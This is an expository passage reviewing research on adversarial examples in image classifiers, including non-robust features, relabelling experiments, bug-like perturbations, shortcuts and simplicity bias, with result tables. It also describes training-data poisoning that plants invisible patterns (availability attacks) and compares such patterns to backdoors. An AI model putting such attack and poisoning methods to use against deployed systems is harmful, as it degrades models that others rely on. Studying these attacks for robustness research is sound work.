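In a separate check on one class, trucks, Salvatore and colleagues started the search from photographs of other classes. They found that the distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, and that the two were strongly correlated across networks. They didn't recompute the participation ratio for the samples that started from photographs.

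The correlation with robust accuracy is weaker evidence of a cause, because no experiment changed the participation ratio directly while holding the rest of the training fixed. Adversarial training forces a network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, which could both push the confident regions away and change their shape. The two correlations also aren't independent, since the further a search moves the starting noise, the more chance it has to narrow the noise's even spread. The fixed threshold adds to the difference. A probability of 0.9 is ordinary for a standard network, but robust networks usually give only 0.6 to 0.7 to test photographs that they label correctly, so the search has to find images that they classify with unusually high confidence.

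Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend with their own measure. Networks that coped better with corrupted images had class regions of higher dimension. The results don't contradict each other, because robustness to corruption is different from robustness to attack, but they show that lower dimension doesn't always make a network more robust.

Salvatore and colleagues argue for a causal link in a toy model, where the perceptual manifold is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions inside an n-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

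(n − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius and the second term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6). Each extra dimension removes one direction in which the ellipsoid can miss the point. For n = 3072 and ellipsoids of roughly the size they estimated for a real network, the squared distance falls from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7, about four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 permits. The toy model shows that dimension can affect distance, without bringing the set as close as adversarial examples are.

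Tanay and Griffin's classification problem with black and white half-images shows that high dimension isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples. Starting from noise, a search for a confident "white" image would only have to brighten the right half a little. The results would still vary in nearly every direction, so their participation ratio would be close to the maximum. Yet the classifier has no adversarial examples, because its training images lie far from the decision boundary, even though noise lies close to it.

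## Do classifiers use predictive patterns that people cannot see?

The tilted-boundary account does not explain why training would put a large weight on a direction in which photographs hardly vary. One possible reason is that the small variation in that direction predicts the label. Suppose golden retrievers and container ships differed slightly but very reliably in some faint texture. Standard training would reward a classifier for using that texture, and an attacker who altered it could change the predicted label. This is the stronger version of the shortcut explanation, in which the error comes from a real predictive pattern.

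Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They claim that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise well.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the natural distribution. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if, for some positive number γ,

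the average of [ the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A robust feature still agrees with the label on average after an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way allowed. A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average in natural images, but the attacker's changes can make it disagree on average.

In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. The standard loss depends only on how useful each feature is, so training does not favor a tail or ears over a faint texture that predicts equally well. Adversarial training measures the loss after the attack, so relying on non-robust features increases the loss.

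The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but argue that such combinations can't explain their experimental results, because a network couldn't learn to classify natural images from changes to the useless part alone.

### How a faint pattern can outweigh a visible one

Suppose objects of classes A and B differ in eleven independent Gaussian measurements. People notice only one, a strong measurement with a mean of +3 in class A and −3 in class B and a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are faint, each with a mean of +0.02 in class A and −0.02 in class B and a standard deviation of 0.01.

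The best possible classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. A measurement with class means ±μ, standard deviation σ and value v contributes 2μv/σ², which is 6v for the strong measurement and 400v for each faint one. If every measurement is at its class A mean, the strong one contributes 18 and each of the ten faint ones contributes 8, so the object's log-odds are 18 + 10 × 8 = 98.

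An attacker now moves all ten faint measurements from +0.02 to −0.02. This moves the object by √10 × 0.04 = 0.126, about an eighth of the strong measurement's standard deviation. The log-odds become 18 − 80 = −62, so the classifier answers B with near certainty, while a person still answers A.

Under the definition, each faint measurement has a usefulness of 0.89 after rescaling, and the change of 0.04 turns this into −0.89. The strong measurement has a usefulness of 0.95, and an attacker who applied the whole 0.126 to it would lower that only to 0.91. The faint measurements also make the gradient steep. The decision boundary is 0.077 from a typical object, compared with 3 for a classifier that uses only the strong measurement.

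Each value in the altered object is ordinary on its own. A strong measurement of +3 is typical of class A, and faint measurements of −0.02 are typical of class B. But the two almost never occur together. An object from class A would need all ten faint measurements to be four standard deviations from their means, and one from class B would need a strong measurement six standard deviations from its mean. The second case is much more likely, and it gives the altered object a density of e^-18, or about 10^-8, relative to the peak.

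The faint measurements cause this error, not the low density. If the strong measurement rises from 3 to 9 and the faint ones stay the same, the density falls by exactly the same factor, but the log-odds rise to 134 and the classifier is right. Using the faint measurements still makes the classifier far more accurate on natural objects. The strong measurement alone points to the wrong class about once in 740 draws, while all eleven together do so about once in a trillion.

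If an object with the altered measurements occurred naturally, the odds would be e^62 to 1 that it belonged to class B. The classifier's answer is wrong only because an attacker started with an object from class A and altered it, which does not happen in the natural distribution. By contrast, the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied gave answers away from the data that depended on weights left over from random initialization.

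Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the two classes are Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Standard learning gives a classifier with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. This classifier effectively measures distance in standard deviations of the data, so a change of 0.04 in a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as four units. The attacker, however, is limited by the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to this mismatch, and prove that for a fixed total variance, the attacker's extra damage is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction.

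They also show what adversarial training does in this model. It learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. A direction with true variance v gets the learned variance

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. In the example, a root-mean-square perturbation length of 0.126 corresponds to λ = 500. The learned variance of each faint measurement rises from 0.0001 to 0.0025, so its weight drops from 400 to 16, while the strong measurement's weight hardly changes. The attack then lowers the log-odds only from 21.1 to 14.7, and the classifier still answers A. In exchange, it now makes about one error in 5000 natural draws instead of one in a trillion.

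The example shows that invisible features can cause adversarial examples, but not that photographs contain such features. Results on Gaussian data can also fail to hold for real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian problem in which a classifier is perfectly accurate on clean test data even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which doesn't happen on CIFAR-10.

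### Removing non-robust features from a dataset

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to select features from CIFAR-10, in four steps:

1. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the layer just before the network's output.
2. They picked another training image at random, regardless of its class.
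3. They changed that second image's pixels by gradient descent, for 1000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x.
4. They gave the result the label of x.

The features that the robust network uses then match the label. All other features come from the random starting image, so they shouldn't predict the label. The researchers trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network. The attacks in the table have an L2 budget.

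| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.25 | Accuracy at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training, which included no attacks, produced a partly robust network once the training images had been changed. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images weren't simply encoding the first network's weights. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

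But the new network kept less than a third of the original robust network's accuracy at the larger budget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found only limited robustness when they used AutoAttack, under an L∞ budget, against networks trained on such data. The experiment is good evidence that changing the training images changes robustness, but it doesn't show that the procedure removed the fragile features and left the rest.

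### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests more directly whether the perturbations contain useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues began with a classifier trained in the standard way. For each training image, they picked a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the classifier assign the image to that class. They relabelled the altered image with the target class and trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images. For example, the new training set included images labelled "cat" that a person would still clearly see as dogs.

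They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of an image doesn't predict its new label. With fixed targets, every image of one class gets the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content predicts the new label perfectly, but a classifier that relied on it would be wrong on the real test set.

The L2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Both budgets allow a typical change of about two steps per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

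| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original classes. If each original class has the same number of test images, always answering "dog" scores about 58 per cent. But neither way of relabelling makes "dog" the most common training label, so label frequency would not have biased the new networks towards that answer.

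The networks learned to recognise ordinary objects from training images whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55 per cent (random targets) and 44 per cent (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that other researchers collected separately. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from quirks of the original test images.

The fixed-target result is lower but in one respect more striking, because the network could have fitted its training labels by learning to call everything that looks like a dog a cat, and so on for the other classes. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, and it matched them only 16.2 per cent of the time. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on the resulting images did learn the shifted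 labels, matching them 65.5 per cent of the time and the correct ones only 5.8 per cent. So the outcome depended on what the perturbations contained.

Theory partly explains how a new classifier can learn from adversarial perturbations. An L2 attack on a linear classifier adds a multiple of the classifier's weights to the image, so a new linear classifier can recover those weights from the perturbations. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. The earlier *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* reaches a similar conclusion for simpler networks and data, even when the perturbation changes only a few pixels.

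The effect also appears in medical images, not just everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, using an L∞ budget of 4/255. All five new networks scored well above chance. On tissue slides, for example, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

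Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint pattern from different photographs of the same classes, a perturbation that reverses the pattern can fool both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained on ordinary images instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled those that had learned more from the fixed-target images. This was also true when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the intended wrong label. With only five architectures, though, some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results.

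### Would a network choose such patterns?

The relabelled images can't show how heavily ordinary classifiers rely on these features. PGD makes the target class's pattern as strong as the perturbation limit allows, which may be much stronger than in any natural photograph. Other experiments test more generally which cues networks use when several predict the label.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added invisible artificial patterns to training images. They generated a random cluster of patterns for each class, with flat boundaries separating the clusters, and built each pattern from patches of 8 × 8 pixels. They scaled the patterns down to a typical change of 6/255 per pixel value and added them to the images of the matching class. The labels stayed correct and the objects remained plainly visible.

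A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images was 13.5 per cent accurate on clean test images, compared with 94.7 per cent after ordinary training. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 11.0 per cent. The networks had learned the planted patterns and almost nothing about the objects. When the researchers altered only one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was 2.7 per cent on that class and unaffected on the other nine.

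Yu and colleagues also tested a method that uses adversarial perturbations as the planted patterns. It perturbs the training images to fool an already trained network but keeps their correct labels. A new network trained on these images scored 6.25 per cent on clean images, worse than guessing. This result fits the relabelling experiment. If the perturbations carry patterns from other classes, a network that learns to pair them with the original labels will make systematic mistakes on clean images.

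Planted patterns predict the label perfectly and are very easy to learn, which may not be true of natural ones. A linear model could fit four earlier kinds of planted perturbation with at least 91.5 per cent accuracy, but clean CIFAR-10 images with only 49.9 per cent. When Yu and colleagues left out the square patches, the usual random cropping and flipping disrupted the patterns, and accuracy on clean images stayed high. The experiment shows that networks will use an invisible pattern if it is reliable and simple enough, but not how often photographs contain one.

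Classifiers have a strong bias toward simple cues, even when every cue is visible. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a cue as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer flat pieces to make the best use of it. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

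Four well-known architectures perfectly classified images that each combined a photograph with a digit. Swapping in random photographs did not change their answers, while swapping in random digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the architectures could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone. In another experiment, with artificial data, networks relied on a simple cue that was right 95 per cent of the time and ignored more complex cues that were always right.

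A preference for simple cues could help explain why networks are vulnerable, because an attacker has to alter only the few cues that a network uses. In the experiment with digits and photographs, 99.3 per cent of a perturbation designed to work on every image fell on the digit. But people can easily see a digit, so a preference for simple cues doesn't by itself produce a preference for faint ones. The evidence also comes from artificial combinations. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such combinations to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

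There is also evidence that real ImageNet classifiers use overly simple cues. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies and directions. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for the small set of frequencies that each class depends on most. They tried random combinations, kept those that gave the lowest loss, and searched within them at finer resolution until about 5 per cent of the frequencies remained.

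Networks could recognise some classes from a small fraction of an image's frequencies. A ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of complete photographs of window screens, but 94 per cent of the versions that kept only 5 per cent of the frequencies. (This measure doesn't count false alarms, so it would also be high if the network labelled most filtered images "window screen".) Networks generally did better on classes with such frequency shortcuts than on other classes. This advantage disappeared in sketches and reversed in paintings, cartoons and similar renditions, which lack the usual textures.

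However, the classes with frequency shortcuts were less affected by the fast gradient sign method than other classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial noise hardly alters the textures involved. The fast gradient sign method is a weak attack, so this isn't strong evidence of robustness, but it does show why shortcuts and non-robust features need separate names. A shortcut can be a robust feature, as grass is when a classifier uses it to recognise cows.

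### From non-robust features to shortcuts

*Natural Jammers* (2026) describes the view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts" as the prevailing one. The argument for it has six premises:

1. Natural images contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Classifiers with standard training rely on them.
3. A classifier that relies on them passes an i.i.d. test, because the features still predict the label in the test images.
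4. A small perturbation can reverse these features without changing the true label, so the classifier fails on altered images that the intended rule would label correctly.
5. The altered images are out-of-distribution.
6. A rule that passes i.i.d. tests but fails out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass is a shortcut.

It follows that the rule a standard classifier learns is a shortcut.

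The relabelling experiment supports the first premise. The second has less direct support, for the reason given above, but adversarial training offers some, because it discourages non-robust features and also lowered clean accuracy in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. The third and fourth follow largely from the definitions, provided that the classifier relies on these features enough that reversing them changes its answer. The fifth is true of most attacks on clean photographs but doubtful for very noisy images, where Ford and colleagues found errors well inside the distribution. The sixth is the definition that Geirhos and colleagues gave.

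This conclusion applies to the classifier's rule as a whole. A particular adversarial example exploits a shortcut only if its perturbation works by altering a useful feature, which must be shown separately. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every perturbation works this way, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs". The next section covers these exceptions and the replies to the relabelling experiment.

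### Does a worst-case test make every imperfect rule a shortcut?

The sixth premise seems too broad, because it allows any out-of-distribution test, including one made by searching for a particular classifier's mistakes. A classifier might follow the intended rule everywhere except on one exact arrangement of pixels, which looks like a slightly noisy panda but is labelled a poodle. In practice it would pass every i.i.d. test. It would fail an out-of-distribution test made of that single image, which the intended rule would pass. Its rule would therefore be a shortcut by the definition, although it relies on no misleading cue. A search for mistakes would have the same result for any classifier with an error somewhere off the distribution, so "shortcut" would mean little more than "imperfect".

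Geirhos and colleagues partly guard against this. They say a good out-of-distribution test should involve a clear shift in distribution, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. The noisy panda fails the last condition. A set of adversarial examples made for one network might fail it too, if they seldom fool other networks. The smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues made for one MNIST network seldom fooled another, while larger ones did so much more often. Whether an attack meets this condition could therefore depend on the size of its perturbations.

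A second way to meet the objection is to call something a shortcut only when a predictive pattern causes the error. This stronger sense excludes the noisy panda and the networks of Melamed and colleagues, whose sensitive directions had nothing to do with the labels. It still includes non-robust features. The relabelling experiment supports including them because a second network learned from the perturbations to label natural images, which it wouldn't have learned from arbitrary errors in the first network. Under this definition, the argument still holds for adversarial examples that exploit such features, but it no longer claims that every successful attack reveals a shortcut.

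Even so, the faint measurements in the worked example fail only when someone attacks them. Grass is a poor cue for cows even without an attacker, because cows sometimes stand on beaches. If non-robust features were equally reliable in every natural setting, they would count as shortcuts only because someone could attack them. It therefore matters whether they also fail on tests that nobody designed around a particular classifier.

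Li and colleagues found one way in which non-robust features are less widely useful than other features. They built datasets of robust and non-robust features with the four-step method above, then trained networks on them by methods that don't use labels, such as removing noise from images. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. The table compares these classifiers' accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with the accuracy reached when networks were trained on ordinary images by the same method.

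| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Removing noise from images | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Matching altered copies of the same image | 77.5% | 7.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They extracted both robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels, which may favour that method, but the robust features remained useful under other methods. However, their comparison changes the training method rather than the test images, so it doesn't by itself show that non-robust features meet the definition of a shortcut.

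Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on medical images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression, that were not designed to fool a network. Adversarially trained networks, which rely mainly on robust features, did better under corruption than networks with standard training on four of the five datasets, all but the chest X-rays for pneumonia. On tissue slides, corruption reduced the standard network's accuracy from 88.6 to 24.9 per cent and the adversarially trained network's from 76.1 to 45.8 per cent. On corrupted retinal scans, the standard network's accuracy was 27.7 per cent and the adversarially trained network's was 60.9 per cent.

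These results fit the view that non-robust features fail even without an attacker, but adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses. It also makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in general, which could help with noise and compression regardless of its features. Mouton and colleagues didn't train any network to cope with the corruptions, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test independently collected images, such as scans from other hospitals, where the pneumonia network that used hospital markings had failed.

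## Do adversarial examples exploit those patterns or faults in the network?

Ordinary attacks exploit both the patterns and faults in the network, in proportions that depend on the perturbation budget and on how the attacker searches for a perturbation. The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations PGD finds contain useful patterns, but it doesn't show that all perturbations do. Researchers call an adversarial example a bug if it works only because of an accident in one network's weights.

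### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such perturbations on purpose. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so it may pick up real cues along the way. If aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, for instance, the gradient towards "aeroplane" may turn a picture of a dog slightly bluer. To cancel cues like this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which differed from the attacked network only in their random initial weights. The attack then looked for an altered image x′ with a low value of

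L(f, x′, target label) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, true label) over the ten extra networks,

where L is the loss and f is the attacked network. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. A cue that all the networks have learned lowers the first term but raises the second, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

Nakkiran tested the results on a freshly trained network that wasn't among the ten. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, giving each class the label of the next. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2.

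| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Network trained on the relabelled images: correct labels | Same network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made for and almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels, as a person would expect, so its accuracy on the correct labels was much worse than chance.

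The second term also rewards changes that make a dog look more like a dog to the other ten networks, which could have helped the new network learn the shifted labels. A replication with random targets avoids this problem because the original class is unrelated to the new label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues report that a network trained on such images scored 11.3 per cent on ordinary test images, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0 per cent when the perturbations came from PGD.

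Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile on data that have no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost all test images. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. It became fragile because fitting the mislabelled images bent its decision boundary around them.

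In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the relabelling experiment, accepted all this. They wrote that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to claim that useful features are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, so removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens one of their arguments. If attacks transfer because networks share features, then perturbations that don't transfer should teach a new network nothing, as Nakkiran found.

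### How often do ordinary attacks find bugs?

Nakkiran had to search for bugs with a special attack, so his experiment can't show how often PGD finds them by itself. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output probabilities. They then compared the averaged output for the original image with that for the altered one:

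score = JS(original, altered) / typical JS between clean images of the two classes.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The two classes are the image's true class and the wrong class produced by the attack. A score near 1 means the copies respond as differently to the original and altered images as they would to, say, a typical dog and a typical cat. A score near 0 means the copies hardly react to the perturbation, so the perturbation must exploit something peculiar to the attacked network.

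The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
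| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, although the network still classified two-thirds of the images correctly at that budget. At 8/255, almost none of the successful attacks were bugs. But these figures describe only the images PGD ends with, and PGD keeps going after it reaches the decision boundary. An image with a bug 1/255 away still has that bug when the budget is 8/255, but the larger budget lets PGD change shared features as well, and it follows the gradient until it does.

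Sharpness-aware minimisation gives some evidence that these are two separate weaknesses. It removed more than half of the bugs at 1/255, but the smallest L∞ change needed to alter the features shared by the copies stayed at about 3/255, the same as for standard training. Adversarial training raised that figure to about 13/255. Bugs are also easier to undo with random changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used in training, 95 per cent of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, while 86 per cent of the examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one.

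A low score is better evidence of a bug than a high score is of a feature, because the copies share their architecture and training images. A fault that comes from the architecture would probably appear in all of them and get a high score. Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range, and the cut-off at 0.10 is for convenience.

### Other explanations of the relabelling result

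Even when a new network does learn something from the perturbations, it may not be learning from non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined the version of the experiment with random targets. An attack towards "cat" may make a picture very slightly more cat-like in ways that a robust classifier would also detect. The perturbation is too small to reverse a robust feature, but with random targets that feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label, so a slight change is enough to create a correlation.

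To measure this leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, using the relabelled images. With random targets, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 63.3 per cent for the full network of Ilyas and colleagues. (Goh compares his figure with 88 per cent, but that was their result for Restricted ImageNet.) Robust features therefore account for at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance, and more complex robust features might account for more. With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8 per cent, below chance, so he found no leakage. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version to avoid leakage, since its robust features point to the wrong answer.

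The evidence therefore comes mostly from the fixed-target result, which varies considerably between studies. Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7 per cent, Crawford and colleagues 33.4 per cent, and Nakkiran 33.2 and 23.7 per cent for two versions of PGD. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported 21.9 per cent. All of these are at least twice the rate expected from guessing. But in Nakkiran's L∞ version, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How much a network relies on the faint patterns over the visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

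Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, an MNIST network labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained on those pictures and labels correctly classified 91 per cent of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

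Engstrom and colleagues reply that the leaked information is the set of features the first network uses. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a second network can learn that association from the mistake and apply it correctly to real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's images also have labels that match the first network's predictions, yet a new network learns nothing from them, so matching those predictions can't be enough on its own.

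Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically, without mentioning features. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes a small distance ε below each cat picture and ε above each picture of guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to just beyond the boundary, and each guacamole up by 2ε. The second network must put the displaced cats on the guacamole side. Its boundary first settles near the displaced pictures and then bends back by ε to fit their labels, which leaves it ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamoles. The first network's boundary was in the same place, so the second network classifies the original pictures correctly.

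Shamir and colleagues say that this doesn't necessarily contradict the account in terms of features, and both accounts predict the basic result. Their predictions differ when no pattern in the data predicts the labels. If geometry is enough to explain the result, a second network trained on the first one's adversarial examples should still reproduce its boundary. One of Wallace's demonstrations comes close to testing this. He gave 32 random points in a plane random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial versions with the wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would get about 16. That favours geometry, though it is a single small example, and the second network recovered memorised labels rather than learning anything that would apply to new points.

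Nakkiran's images count against the geometric account for the same reason that they count against Wallace's. They too lie just across the first network's boundary, so on either account the second network should have recovered that boundary from them. A defender could answer that thousands of directions lead off the manifold, and that the second network didn't have to bend its boundary along the particular ones that Nakkiran's attack used. But the geometry alone doesn't explain why different networks share the directions that PGD finds, and shared predictive patterns would.

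### Are the faint patterns separate from the visible ones?

Li and colleagues, whose Tiny-ImageNet results appeared in the last section, count a feature as truly useful only if it stays useful under every learning method they tried, including filling in hidden patches of an image. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images gave under the same method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31 per cent.

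They also found that adversarial examples transferred easily between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues see this as further evidence that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compare the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

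The evidence does not fully support the comparison. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to reinforce a pattern that changes each pixel by a step or two, whatever the pattern predicts. The network's failure to learn the pattern shows that only some training methods reward it. The transfer results are consistent with attacks working only on networks that use the patterns they alter.

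Springer and colleagues asked whether the faint patterns are related to the visible ones. A non-robust feature might respond to a quirk of the dataset unrelated to the object, or to a small part of something people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In the second case, the feature would be fragile only because the part is small.

To distinguish the two, they trained networks on images relabelled so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images built from an adversarially trained network's features, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the faint patterns were unrelated quirks, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On the CIFAR-10 version, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the networks scored 21 to 23 per cent with random targets and 11 to 14 per cent with fixed targets,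 which rule out Goh's leakage. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11 per cent, the fixed-target networks scored 22 to 24 per cent. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small, but with fixed targets the robust features pushed the networks towards wrong answers, so the true overlap is probably larger.

The test images may not be as free of fragile patterns as the procedure intends. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such "robust" images lose most of their robustness at larger budgets. At 8/255 their accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network that produced the images. Li and colleagues had taken a similar drop as a sign that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone, but Crawford and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of successful attacks at that budget changed features shared by the copies. The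 networks had therefore learned fragile features again from images that were supposed to lack them. They attribute this to entanglement, meaning that a robust feature contains smaller useful parts and a network trained in the standard way can learn to rely on those parts. This weakens Springer and colleagues' test as a clean separation but supports their conclusion.

Their hypothesis also implies that if sturdier patterns are the ones that different networks share, an attacker should get better transfer by making perturbations on a slightly robust network. They found that targeted attacks from a standard CIFAR-10 network hardly transferred, while those from a network trained with a tiny L2 budget of about 1/16 transferred far more often.

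### Interference between stored features

A network may also be fragile because of the way it stores what it has learned. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and much research on the inside of networks assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 200 numbers has room for only 200 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, though, the layer can hold many more by letting the directions overlap a little. This is superposition. When features with directions vᵢ are present in amounts aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

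aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

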